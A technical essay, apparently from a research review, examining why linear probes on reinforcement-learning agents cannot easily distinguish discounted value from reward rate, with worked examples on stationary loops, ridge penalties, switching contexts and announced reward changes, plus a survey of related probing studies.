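Averaging the network's activity over each block doesn't remove the correlation between value and reward rate. A linear probe's prediction from average activity equals the average of its predictions at each moment. If the probe predicts value perfectly at each moment, its block averages are perfectly correlated with the reward rate, which makes block averages the worst data for telling the two apart.

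With only two contexts, any quantity whose average differs between them, not just value, has a correlation of 1 or −1 with the reward rate, because two points always lie on a line. Adding a third context with a reward rate in between rules out quantities whose averages don't fall on that line, but it doesn't rule out value, because value's averages do fall on it.

The same general problem arises in studies of groups of people. Robinson showed in 1950 that correlations between group averages can differ markedly from correlations between individuals, as *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* recounts. *How group structure impacts the numbers at risk for coronary artery disease* gives a more recent example, using data from 263,087 participants in the UK Biobank health study. Across individuals, a genetic risk score for coronary artery disease had a correlation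 of 0.009 with a risk estimate based on other factors. Across the averages of the 21 assessment centres, the correlation was 0.39, though with so few centres this could be chance. For value and reward rate, the rise to 1 follows from the definitions and does not depend on the data.

### Changes that leave the link intact

If we plot average value against reward rate, all stationary contexts fall on the same line through the origin, with slope 1/(1−γ). Changing the environment can move a context along the line but not off it, so several changes that seem promising fail to separate value from reward rate.

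Adding a constant to every reward can remove the offset from a single loop, but not from two loops with different reward rates. Subtracting 1.5 from every reward in both loops changes their reward rates from 1 and 2 to −0.5 and 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the offsets change from 10 and 20 to −5 and 5, so they still differ by 10. The centred values don't change either, so the correlation stays the same. If the constant differs between contexts, it changes the spread of reward rates and hence the correlation, but the averages stay on the line.

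The same reasoning applies to agents that subtract a running average from their rewards as they learn. Naik and colleagues show in their work on reward centring that an error of k in the estimated reward rate shifts all the learned values by a constant of size k/(1−γ). If the agent uses one estimate of 1.5 for both loops, the estimate is 0.5 too high in the poor loop and 0.5 too low in the rich one. These errors shift the learned values by −5 and 5 respectively, just as if the designer had changed the rewards. Centring removes the correlation between the critic's output and the reward rate only if the estimate adapts to each context. The critic then has to learn only centred values, but the agent still stores an estimate of the reward rate separately.

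Rescaling doesn't reduce the correlation either. Multiplying every reward in every context by ten also multiplies the reward rates, offsets and centred values by ten, and the factor cancels in the formula. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation before the analysis also leaves the correlation unchanged.

Adding contexts of the same kind adds points to the same line. The correlation depends on the spread of their reward rates, not on how many contexts there are. With eleven three-state loops whose reward rates run from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.1, the correlation at γ = 0.9 is 0.92 instead of 0.965, because most of the rates are closer to the middle. At γ = 0.99 it is 0.9992 instead of 0.9997. Extending the range to rates of 1, 2, 3 and 4 raises the correlation at γ = 0.9 to 0.98. Recording more data from the same contexts makes estimates more precise but doesn't change the variance inflation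 factor.

Making the reward rates nearly equal can also lower the correlation. With loops that yield 3 and 3.3, it falls to 0.48 at γ = 0.9, though it is still 0.985 at γ = 0.99. However, this leaves less variation in reward rate for a probe to detect. The average values of the two loops also remain exactly proportional to their reward rates. The correlation is lower only because value varies more between the states of a loop than between the loops.

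### Sampling unusual states

All these results assume that the data contain states in proportion to the time the agent spends in them over the long run. Researchers often sample differently, for example by recording the first steps after a reset or by aligning the data to a cue. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the identity between average value and reward rate is then only approximate. The centred value no longer has to average zero in each context and can be correlated with the reward rate.

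This can raise or lower the correlation. If a researcher records only state A in each of the three-state loops, value doesn't vary within a context, and the correlation is 1 at any γ. If she records only A in the poor loop and only B in the rich one, the values at γ = 0.5 are 3.43 and 1.71, so value is lower in the richer context and the correlation is −1. This reversal can't happen when γ is above about 0.71, because every state in the rich loop then has a higher value than any state in the poor one.

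Resets can also weaken the correlation without reversing it. Suppose that after a reset the agent walks 100 steps without reward before it reaches the loop, and that half of the data come from this walk. At γ = 0.9, the correlation with the long-run reward rate falls from 0.965 to 0.34, because the agent's value is close to zero for most of the walk in both contexts. At γ = 0.99, it falls from 0.9997 to 0.76. At γ = 0.999, where the walk is short compared with the horizon, it is still 0.995. We should expect this from Jin and Sidford's bound, which holds for any distribution of starting states. If the horizon is much longer than the environment's mixing time, (1−γ)V stays close to the reward rate even when the sample is very unrepresentative.

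If resets happen regularly and the agent's values continue across them, the reward rate includes the unrewarded steps, and the formula applies again as long as the data contain those steps in the right proportion. Riemer and colleagues faced a similar problem in choosing starting states for their measurements. They used reservoir sampling, which keeps a fixed number of states from a long run and gives the state at each step the same chance of selection, so states the agent visited often were more likely to appear in the sample.

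## What a probe can show when its target has a near-duplicate

Suppose an agent has learned the poor and rich three-state loops, with reward rates of 1 and 2, at γ = 0.99. Its activity contains only discounted value, and it keeps no running average or other estimate of its reward rate. A linear probe trained to predict reward rate from this activity still has an R² of 0.9993, the square of the correlation between value and reward rate.

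The probe divides value by about 100. Its readings run from 0.990 to 1.010 in the poor loop and from 1.980 to 2.020 in the rich one, with a typical error of 0.013. New data from the same loops give the same score. On a third loop with a reward rate of 3, which was not used to fit the probe, its average reading is 2.999.

Likewise, if an agent represented only its reward rate, a probe for value would have an R² of 0.9993. High accuracy for one quantity therefore can't show that the agent has a separate estimate of it. The general problem is that probes detect correlations in a network's activations rather than causal variables, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's open questions.

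The researcher could also train a second probe for value and compare their scores. In the value-only agent, the value probe scores 1 and the rate probe scores 0.9993. With enough noise in the activity to bring the value probe down to 0.9, the rate probe scores 0.8994. She would have to rely on a difference of 0.0006, which small differences in how well the two probes were fitted could easily exceed.

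### Differences between states

Even in stationary contexts, value and reward rate differ slightly from state to state, so they can be separated to some degree. The table shows value multiplied by 1−γ, which puts it on the same scale as reward rate. It also includes a running average of reward with a step size of 0.01, since an agent that tracks its reward rate would probably use an estimate like this rather than the exact rate.

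| Loop and state | True reward rate | Scaled value | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, A (reward comes next) | 1 | 1.010 | 0.990 |
| Poor, B (reward has just come) | 1 | 0.990 | 1.010 |
| Poor, C | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rich, A | 2 | 2.020 | 1.980 |
| Rich, B | 2 | 1.980 | 2.020 |
| Rich, C | 2 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

In the poor loop, scaled value is 0.02 higher in A than in B, while the true reward rate is the same in both. The running average again differs in the opposite direction, and here it is 0.02 lower in A. Because the two gaps are the same size, the researcher should look at the sign of the gap as well as its size.

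How much data does this take? Suppose each probe reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.96. To detect a gap δ between two states with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, she needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1² / δ²

readings per state. For δ = 0.02, n is about 390. Each lap visits every state once, so this takes 390 laps, or 1,170 steps, which is very little for a simulated agent. In the rich loop the gap is twice as large and about 97 readings per state are enough. If she finds no gap at all with 390 readings per state, the 95% confidence interval is roughly ±0.014, which rules out the 0.02 that value would produce.

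The number of readings needed grows with the square of the horizon once γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.9, the gap is 0.21 and a few readings are enough. At γ = 0.999, the gap is 0.002 and each state needs about 39,000 readings.

These numbers assume independent noise, but activity in a recurrent network often drifts slowly, so a reading that is too high on one lap tends to be too high on the next. If the correlation from lap to lap is 0.9, and the readings for A and B come from different stretches of the recording, the test needs 19 times as much data, or about 7,400 readings per state. Comparing each visit to A with the visit to B one step later instead cancels most of the drift. If the drift fades steadily, about 14 laps are then enough.

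Noise that depends on the state is a more serious problem because more data won't average it out. In the loops, the reward arrives on the step from A to B, so a trace of the latest reward is present in B and absent in A. If the probe puts a weight of just 0.0066 on that trace, its reading in B rises by 0.02 and the gap disappears.

Training encourages this, because the target is the same in every state of a loop. Suppose the agent's activity holds value and the last two rewards. With weights of 0.0066 and 0.0033 on those rewards and a suitable weight on value, the probe gives the exact reward rate in every state of both loops. Its readings are flat within each loop and its R² is 1, even though the agent has no estimate of its reward rate. Flat readings therefore show that the rate can be computed from the agent's activity, but the probe may be computing it rather than the agent.

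Training the probe only in A, using both loops, avoids this problem. The last two rewards are always zero in A, so a probe with even a slight penalty on its weights gives them no weight. When the researcher then applies the probe to every state of the poor loop, a probe that relies on value outputs 1 in A, 0.99 in C and 0.98 in B, while one that relies on a rate signal outputs 1 in all three.

Nonlinear responses can also hide the gap. With only two contexts, the reward rate is 1 whenever value is near 100 and 2 whenever value is near 200. An S-shaped function of value that levels off near both numbers therefore gives nearly flat readings within each loop. A nonlinear probe can learn such a function, and a linear probe can read it from the network if a unit already saturates at both ends. Conversely, a reward rate signal will show the gap expected of value if the network responds to the rate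 2% more strongly in A than in B.

A third loop helps rule out the S-shaped function. If its reward is 3.06 per lap (3/γ²), its value in B equals the poor loop's value in A. No function of value alone can give different readings for these two states, but their reward rates differ by 2%. This difference is again about 0.02, so detecting it takes about the same amount of data. The third loop doesn't help with a probe that combines value with information about the state, or with a genuine rate signal whose strength varies between states.

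### Penalties and larger probes

Even if the agent does have a separate estimate of its reward rate, a probe may not isolate it. The reason is the penalty in ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the mean squared error. Suppose one unit holds the reward rate and another holds scaled value, and the researcher trains a probe for reward rate on the two loops. These are the weights she gets:

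| Penalty λ | Weight on the rate unit | Weight on the value unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.001 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

With no penalty, the probe puts all its weight on the correct unit. But the two units carry almost the same signal, and two weights of one half have a smaller sum of squares than a 1 and a 0, so even a tiny penalty makes the probe spread its weight over both. At λ = 0.001, which is small compared with the reward rate's variance of 0.25 over the two loops, the penalty lowers R² only from 1 to 0.99985.

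A probe for value learns almost the same weights as the probe for rate. At λ = 0.001, its weights are 0.46 on the rate unit and 0.54 on the value unit. Without a penalty, the two probes would use entirely separate units; with the penalty, their weights have a cosine similarity of 0.99. This overlap comes from the penalty, so it is not evidence that the agent uses one shared code for both quantities.

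The penalty also weakens the comparison between states. A rate probe that puts 0.46 of its weight on the value unit will show a gap of 0.009 between A and B in the poor loop, even though a flat rate signal was available. Similar gaps can come from an agent that holds both quantities or from one that holds value plus a partial trace of recent rewards, so an intermediate gap alone is weak evidence for either.

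A larger probe wouldn't solve the problem, because the value-only agent has no rate signal for any probe to find, and a more flexible probe is better at constructing one, for instance by learning the S-shaped function above. A larger probe also may not predict much better. In the comparison of value probes on Qwen3-4B, where the linear probe had the highest correlation, *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* reports that the best neural-network probe lowered the mean absolute error only from 0.124 to 0.117.

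### Experiments with correlated concepts

Several recent studies have measured how correlated targets affect probes. None of them used reward rate and value, but in some, the experimenters could set the correlation and knew the correct answer.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar that labels each sentence with four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They then repeated selected sentences to create a correlation between two labels, such as positive sentiment and science. For each label, they trained a linear probe on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and measured how well the probe's output correlated with the true label.

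The probes' scores stayed about the same up to a training correlation of 0.5 and then fell. Up to a correlation of 0.9, the probes still did better than sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn without labels to break activations down into a small number of active features. One kind of autoencoder, trained on the differences between pairs of inputs, scored steadily even at a correlation of 1. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that in theory a couple of examples in which the concepts don't vary together can be enough.

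This supports the idea that value and reward rate are separable in principle, since they differ in states A and B. However, their correlation in the two loops is already 0.51 at γ = 0.5, about where these probes began to perform poorly, and it is 0.9997 at γ = 0.99. The threshold of 0.5 may not apply here, because Mueller and colleagues studied only labels with a few distinct categories, while value and reward rate are continuous.

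A second study looked at false positives, where a probe attributes a concept to a network that doesn't rely on it. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained 90 image classifiers on synthetic pictures. Of the 100 concepts in their pool, 85 had no influence on the networks' activity, and they correlated some of these irrelevant concepts with a relevant one. As this correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant concepts rose by a factor of 8 to 12.

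They found the same thing in a skin cancer classifier whose training pictures never included a microscope lens. They tested it on pictures in which the lens appeared mostly alongside melanoma. As the correlation between lens and melanoma in the test pictures increased from 0.30 to 0.94, the probe's score for the lens rose until it made up 12% of the total for all concepts, even though only the test data had changed.

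The proposed alternative, ICON, measures how much of the variance in a layer's activity each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts. In the synthetic pictures, the importance it assigned to irrelevant concepts rose by a factor of at most 1.2. In the skin-cancer test, it assigned the microscope lens an importance of less than 1% in the last two layers.

But ICON gives all the variance that two concepts share to the one with the larger weight in the fit, a rule that Rane and colleagues acknowledge is a convention. For the value-only agent, if value comes first, it explains 100% of the activity and reward rate adds nothing. If reward rate comes first, it explains 99.93% and value adds 0.07%. The correct order depends on value having a correlation of 1 with the activity while reward rate has 0.9997. Noise or a small imperfection in the critic could reverse the order, and ICON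 would then assign nearly all the variance to a quantity that the agent doesn't represent. ICON works well for screening out concepts that correlate moderately with the real one, but it can't settle a case where almost all the variance is shared.

In the third study, *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) question what a high R² means even when there is no competing concept. They point out that almost any smooth quantity can be read out linearly from a large enough collection of random nonlinear features. In a simulation, they passed two hidden variables through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly, as it did from a trained network.

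They therefore recommend also running the prediction backwards, from the hidden variables to the network's activity, to measure how much of the activity the variables account for. In the simulation, this reverse R² was about 0.2 for wide untrained networks. At a width of 1,024 units, it was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 for one trained without it, although the forward probe had an R² of 1.000 on both. For DINOv3, a pretrained vision model, the forward R² for object positions was 0.88 and the reverse R² was 0.18.

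Reverse prediction would show how much of an agent's activity reward rate accounts for, but it wouldn't separate reward rate from value. In the value-only agent, value predicts the activity with an R² of 1 and reward rate with an R² of 0.9993, the same two numbers as before. Kutluozen and colleagues also suggest testing whether a probe still works under new conditions, but this can separate the two quantities only if the new conditions change the relation between them. A new stationary loop with the same γ doesn't change that relation, which is why the value-only probe did so well on the loop with a reward rate of 3.

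Their experiments also show how much the penalty can affect a comparison. The R² for an untrained version of DINOv3 was 0.33 with a fixed ridge penalty and 0.66 when they chose the penalty by cross-validation. The fixed penalty had penalized the untrained network more heavily because its features varied less. Value and reward rate differ only along a direction with very little variance, so a fixed penalty would also heavily penalize the one part of the activity that distinguishes them.

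An untrained network is an important control for agents with memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes probes on recurrent reinforcement-learning agents, including some that had to remember a cue. The experimenters replayed 200 episodes, kept whole episodes together when they split the data, and added three controls: shuffled labels, a probe on the current observation, and a randomly initialised memory cell. A probe on the untrained cell identified the cue with a score of 0.94 to 1.00. This left almost no room for training to improve the score, and the experimenters declared one of six preregistered predictions untestable.

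The same could happen with reward rate. If a recurrent network receives the latest reward as an input, its activity carries traces of recent rewards even with random weights, and a probe could add these up into a running average. Comparing the network with an untrained copy would reveal this, but a shuffled-label control would not, because the probe would do better than the control whether the network represents the rate or the probe constructs it from those traces.

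### Probes for value in artificial agents

No published study appears to have tested reward rate against discounted value in the activity of an artificial agent, though several have looked for value alone.

In a status update on LessWrong, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues describe searching for value in agents that had learned to play Pong, mostly by playing against themselves. They trained one kind of probe using the critic's output as labels. The other kind had no labels and relied on the fact that a position in a zero-sum game should have opposite values for the two players. The unlabelled probe found a value-like signal in late layers of the critic network, but only the labelled probe found one in the separate network that chooses actions. The unlabelled probe instead picked up which side of the screen the ball was on and which side it was approaching, both of which have the same symmetry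 as value.

This is a simple case of a probe finding something other than its target because both fit the training criterion. Dumas and colleagues didn't measure how well their probes matched value, and they didn't control for reward rate. The missing control may not matter much here, because an agent that plays a symmetric game against an exact copy of itself has an average reward of zero. The offset is therefore also zero, and value consists only of differences between states. Value and reward rate would again be hard to tell apart if the agent faced stronger and weaker opponents in different blocks of games.

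Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3 70B, a language model that received no reward training for the task. The model played 100 runs of 30 episodes of a simple game described in text, making two choices per episode and getting points after the second. A learner with γ = 0.99 described the model's choices better than one with γ = 0, which counts only the next reward.

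They then trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activity and compared their features with the quantities that the γ = 0.99 learner computes. Some features tracked the learner's values, and one had a correlation of 0.58 with its temporal-difference error. Switching off that feature made the model play worse. This is better evidence than a probe score because it shows that the model uses the feature. They found similar correlations in two other language models, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B.

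The study's controls included values learned with γ = 0, values learned from random rewards in a grid-navigation task, and a rule that repeats whatever worked in the best episode so far, but none was a running average of reward. The value features might therefore track only how well the game has been going. As the model learns, its points per episode rise, and so do both the learner's values and any average of recent reward, so such a feature would correlate somewhat with value. It would have trouble explaining differences in value between the available actions, since an average is the same for all of them, but the reported correlations do not separate these differences from the overall rise.

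The temporal-difference error doesn't settle the matter either. In a task that continues indefinitely, writing value as the offset plus the centred value h turns the error into

R + γV(S′) − V(S) = R − ρ + γh(S′) − h(S).

An average-reward learner's temporal-difference error is R − ρ + h(S′) − h(S), where h is the differential value. When γ is close to 1, this error is nearly the same as the discounted error at every step, so a feature that matches one will match the other. The same caution applies to the findings of *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu and Yuksekgonul, 2026), which reports separate groups of neurons for value and for temporal-difference errors.

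Researchers can also use probes to look for plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used them to predict where an agent would move, and where it would push boxes, in the puzzle game Sokoban. The experimenters compared these probes with a baseline to check how much of the prediction the probes were computing themselves. A study of reward rate would need the same check, because a probe can easily compute the rate from value and recent rewards.

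*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) has the closest published design to a within-context test. It studied models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. These models learn by imitating demonstrations and never receive a reward. The probes' target was 0.99 raised to the number of steps left before success, or 0 throughout if the attempt failed. This resembles discounted value with a single reward at the end. Using 1,400 attempts, a linear probe on the model Pi0.5 reached an R² of 0.74 on tasks it had seen and 0.55 on new ones.

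A random projection scored 0.56 and 0.39, so much of this was available without learned features. Because a probe could also succeed by recognising the task or the elapsed time, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step whose targets differed by at least 0.20. The probe gave the higher reading to the moment with the higher target about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting the target from the task alone gave an R² of about zero, so differences in average success between tasks can't explain the result.

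Zhang and colleagues held the context fixed and let value vary. A test for reward rate would also need pairs of states with the same value but different reward rates, like state A in the loop that gives a reward of 3 and state B in the loop that gives 3.06. The foragers that Wispinski and colleagues trained would suit this test, because an agent that followed the marginal value theorem could use a separate estimate of its reward rate.

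## Reward rates that change over time

An agent computes a running average from past rewards, while discounted value is an expectation about future ones. In a stationary context the two agree because past and future rewards are the same on average. A changing reward rate can separate them only if the agent's recent rewards differ from those it can expect next, or if one estimate adjusts more slowly than the other. Either situation occurs only rarely in many experiments that alternate rich and poor blocks.

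The examples below use contexts with reward rates of 1 and 2 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, so value is about 100 or 200 if the context never changes. As before, multiplying value by 1−γ puts it on the same scale as the reward rate.

### Different learning speeds

In the simplest case, the task has one state and the agent gets a reward of ρ at every step. Its critic then works like the earlier one with a single constant feature, so scaled value is a running average of reward with step size α(1−γ). When the reward changes, each update closes a fraction α(1−γ) of the gap between scaled value and the new reward, while a running average with step size β closes a fraction β of its own gap.

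With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, value covers 0.1% of the remaining change per step and the running average covers 1%. Suppose the reward rises from 1 to 2 without warning. After 100 steps, the running average has covered 63% of the change and stands at 1.63, while value has covered about 10% and stands at 110, or 1.10 after scaling. The difference is largest around step 255, when they have covered 92% and 23%. It stays above half its maximum from about step 50 to step 1,050, so samples from this period are the most useful for telling the two apart. Both estimates are still close to the old rate before this period and close to the new one long after it.

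Naik and colleagues also saw slow learning when agents started from scratch in their row of seven states. Without reward centring, the critic began with an error of about ρ/(1−γ), and at γ = 0.99 it learned much more slowly than critics that received centred rewards.

Block length determines how much of a recording is informative. The table shows what happens when the one-state task alternates between rewards of 1 and 2 for a long time, with the step sizes above.

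| Steps per block | Range of running average | Range of scaled value | Correlation between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.27 to 1.73 | 1.475 to 1.525 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 to 2.00 | 1.27 to 1.73 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 to 2.00 | 1.00 to 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 to 2.00 | 1.00 to 2.00 | 0.99 |

In short blocks, both estimates rise steadily in every rich block and fall steadily in every poor one, so they are highly correlated even though value barely changes. In very long blocks, nearly all samples come after both have settled, which also makes the correlation higher. The correlation is lowest when a block lasts about 1,000 steps, which is roughly how long value takes to adjust.

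This method compares how fast the estimates change, and neither estimate predicts the switch. If the agent's running average had β = 0.001, it would match scaled value at every step. Making the critic's constant feature about three times larger would also remove the difference, because the critic would learn about ten times faster.

The correlation between value and reward rate estimates also depends on how the agent updates them. Some agents adjust their reward rate estimate with the temporal-difference error δ, using ρ̂ ← ρ̂ + ηαδ, where η sets how fast the rate estimate changes relative to the value estimate. In the one-state task, each update then changes the rate estimate by exactly η times the change in value, so the two are perfectly correlated throughout the transition. Rojas and Lee point out that in a neural network, δ can differ from the change in value that it causes, and they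 found that rate estimates based on δ could diverge in the Atari game Breakout. They instead update the rate with the actual change in the network's value predictions, which links the two estimates by design.

If an agent centres its rewards with a separate running average, its critic should output zero in both contexts of the one-state task once that average has settled. While the average is still catching up with a higher reward, though, the centred reward is positive, so the critic's output rises. With the step sizes above, it peaks at about 7.8 around step 255 and then takes a few thousand steps to return to zero. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) describes three ways to centre rewards in standard deep learning agents, so a researcher can't predict how the output will change during the transition without knowing which one the agent uses.

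### Contexts that switch at random

Now suppose the agent has experienced many switches and can always tell which context it is in. After each step, the context switches with probability q. The current context has reward rate ρ, and the mean of the two contexts' rates is m.

One step from now, the agent is still in this context with probability 1−q and in the other with probability q. The other rate is as far from the mean as this one, on the opposite side, so the expected difference from the mean shrinks by a factor (1−q) − q = 1−2q. After t steps it has shrunk by (1−2q)ᵗ. Weighting each step by γᵗ and adding up gives

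V = m/(1−γ) + (ρ − m)/(1 − γ(1−2q)).

The first term is the same in both contexts. The second depends on the current rate, with a slope of 1/(1 − γ(1−2q)), and the slope falls as switches become more frequent:

| Switch probability q | Average block (steps) | Slope | Value in poor context | Value in rich context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no switches | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 83 | 108 | 192 |
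| 0.01 | 100 | 34 | 133 | 167 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.8 | 148 | 152 |

Random switching with a fixed q therefore doesn't separate value from the current reward rate, because value is a linear function of the rate and their correlation is still 1. This also holds for three or more contexts if each switch is equally likely to lead to any of the other contexts.

This environment is stationary if we count the context as part of the state. The long-run reward rate is then 1.5 in every row with switches, the offset is 150, and the difference between contexts is part of the centred value.

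Varying q between sessions does help, because it changes the slope. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the current rate in sessions with q = 0.01 and then applies it to sessions with q = 0.1. If the probe relies on the current rate, its outputs are still 1 and 2. If it relies on value, they are 1.43 and 1.57, because value differs much less between the contexts when they switch often.

A running average may also differ less between contexts when the contexts switch often. Random switching of this kind has the same statistics forwards and backwards in time, and a running average with β = 0.01 weights past rewards just as a discount factor of 0.99 weights future ones, so its mean in each context equals the scaled value: 1.33 and 1.67 at q = 0.01, and 1.48 and 1.52 at q = 0.1. The two differ only in timing. Value jumps at the switch and then stays constant, while the running average moves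 gradually toward the new rate. At q = 0.01, their correlation across all steps is 0.58. To distinguish value from a running average, the researcher should therefore compare early and late samples within a block, not just the means of slow and fast sessions.

### Agents that infer the context

Agents often have to work out the context from their rewards. Recurrent networks can do this after training, when their weights are fixed, because their activity carries information from one step to the next. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the weights of such agents change slowly over many episodes, while their activity adapts quickly within each episode. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* reports a similar division in mice, which needed synaptic plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex to improve across sessions but not to adapt within a session.

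Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a recurrent network that received its last action and the resulting reward as inputs. In one experiment, the network chose between two options that gave reward with probabilities p and 1−p. The value of p jumped rarely in some episodes and often in others, and the network could tell which kind of episode it was in only from its rewards. With its weights frozen, the network still collected more reward than a standard learner with the best fixed learning rate. When Wang and colleagues fitted simple learning models to the network's choices, the fitted learning rate was higher in the more volatile episodes.

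The calculation of learning speeds above doesn't apply to such an agent, because the critic's step size α has no further effect once the weights are frozen. The critic's value output then changes because the network's activity changes, and any reward average the network maintains may update faster or slower depending on how volatile the environment is. This particular task also wouldn't reveal much about reward rate, because if p jumps from 0.9 to 0.1, the better option changes but the best available reward rate doesn't.

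After a switch, let b be the probability the agent assigns to being in the rich context, given its rewards so far. If it tracks the context correctly, its best estimate of the current rate is 1 + b, and with q = 0.01 its value estimate is about 133 + 34b. Both are linear functions of b, so they are perfectly correlated even while the agent is unsure which context it is in. This period of uncertainty may also be very short. For example, in the three-state loops, which give rewards of 3 and 6, the agent can identify the context from the first reward after a switch.

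Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, show that value is a weighted sum of beliefs whenever the agent's actions don't affect its observations and rewards. They trained 50-unit recurrent networks only to estimate value, in several tasks. One task had hidden blocks of five trials, in which an odour preceded every reward and the rewards were either all small or all ten times as large. The networks' temporal-difference errors still became almost identical to those of a model that computes beliefs explicitly, and a linear readout could recover the current block from their activity.

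A researcher who decoded the block's reward rate from these networks could easily conclude that they were averaging rewards, although the rate could be decoded from a belief about the block alone. The task is also poorly suited to separating value from rate. The networks used γ = 0.93 per 200-millisecond step, and a trial lasted about 28 steps, so each reward counted for only about an eighth as much as the one a trial earlier, and value mostly reflected the next reward.

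Other studies have found beliefs inside recurrent agents. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) interprets the network's memory as an estimator of the hidden state, which a final layer uses to choose actions. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* reports that a trained agent encodes and updates beliefs in its activity. But Hennig and colleagues also found that linear readouts could recover beliefs from suitably initialised networks with untrained recurrent weights. Trained networks differed from these in how long their activity took to settle after an odour compared with a reward. In a task that omitted some rewards, trained networks with only two units could estimate value well even though their activity encoded beliefs poorly. So an agent can estimate value accurately without fully representing the context.

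Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, trained several kinds of networks to predict sequences of 0s and 1s in which the probability of a 1 changed at unmarked points, so the networks had to infer each switch from the sequence. With their weights frozen after training, the best networks of most kinds predicted nearly as well as exact Bayesian algorithms designed for each pattern of switches. The networks received no rewards, but estimating a hidden reward probability is much the same problem.

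The networks also learned the switching pattern of their training data. Those trained on one pattern and tested on another performed much like the Bayesian algorithm for the training pattern. This affects experiments that vary q. An agent that has only experienced q = 0.01 may keep using the old slope of 34 when the researcher suddenly switches contexts every ten steps, and so not show the predicted change. Its training should include both slow and fast sessions, and each test session has to be long enough for the agent to work out which kind it is in.

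### Changes the agent can foresee

The clearest separation comes when the agent knows about a change before it happens. Suppose it has been in the poor context for a long time and a familiar cue announces that the rich context will begin in τ steps and last indefinitely. Until then it gets 1 per step, and afterwards 2. The extra reward of 1 per step is worth 100 once it starts, and γ^τ times as much now:

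V = 100 + 100γ^τ.

When an announced rise in reward rate from 1 to 2 is τ = 69 steps away, γ^τ is almost exactly one half, so value is already 150 while the reward rate and the running average are both still 1. Value is 113 with 200 steps to go and 190 with 10 steps to go. If the announcement is instead of a fall from 2 to 1, value has dropped from 200 to 150 by the time the fall is 69 steps away. Value is therefore the same 69 steps before either change, although the reward rate is 1 before the rise and 2 before the fall.

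Combining both with announcements that nothing will change gives four conditions:

| Reward rate now | Reward rate from 69 steps ahead | Running average | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 150 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 200 |

If all four are equally common, value and the current rate have a correlation of 0.71. The variance inflation factor is 2, compared with nearly 1,500 for the stationary three-state loops. At τ = 10 the correlation is about 0.11, because by then value depends almost entirely on the upcoming rate.

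In these four conditions, a rate probe with access only to value has an R² of 0.50, compared with 0.9993 in the stationary loops. A value-based probe trained in stationary blocks gives 1.5 here when a rate-based one gives 1. With the same noise as in the earlier test between states A and B, one or two readings per condition are enough to detect this difference, instead of about 390.

The ridge penalty also distorts the probe's weights less. In the stationary loops, a penalty of λ = 0.001 made a rate probe split its weight almost evenly between a rate unit and a value unit. With the same penalty, a rate probe trained on the four conditions has a weight of 0.99 on the rate unit and 0.01 on the value unit.

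To compute value during the countdown, the agent needs to know the current context, the upcoming context and the time remaining. If its activity contains all three, a probe trained on countdown data can find the current rate even if the agent never averages its rewards. It therefore helps to train another probe only in stationary blocks and apply it to the countdown. A reading near 1.5 would indicate that this probe relies on value, and a reading near 1 that it relies on the rate or the context. An agent with separate rate and value units would produce about 1.23, because the penalty splits the weights between them during stationary training.

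Distinguishing a running average from knowledge of the context requires random rewards. If the agent happens to get an unusually large total over the last hundred steps, its running average rises. But its value estimate and its belief about the context stay the same if it is certain of the context and knows that luck doesn't affect future rewards.

Fixed-length blocks can also announce switches, if the agent can keep track of time. When Genewein and colleagues trained networks on segments of constant length, the networks learned to predict the switches perfectly and did as well as an algorithm that was given the switch points. Suppose the reward rate alternates between 1 and 2 every 200 steps and the agent has learned the schedule. During a rich block, the agent's value falls from about 188 to 112 as the next poor block approaches, while a running average of reward with β = 0.01 rises from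 1.12 to 1.88. Over many blocks, the correlation between them is −0.43. If the agent can't keep track of 200 steps, its value will change less before each switch, so the researcher should check that it anticipates the end of a block.

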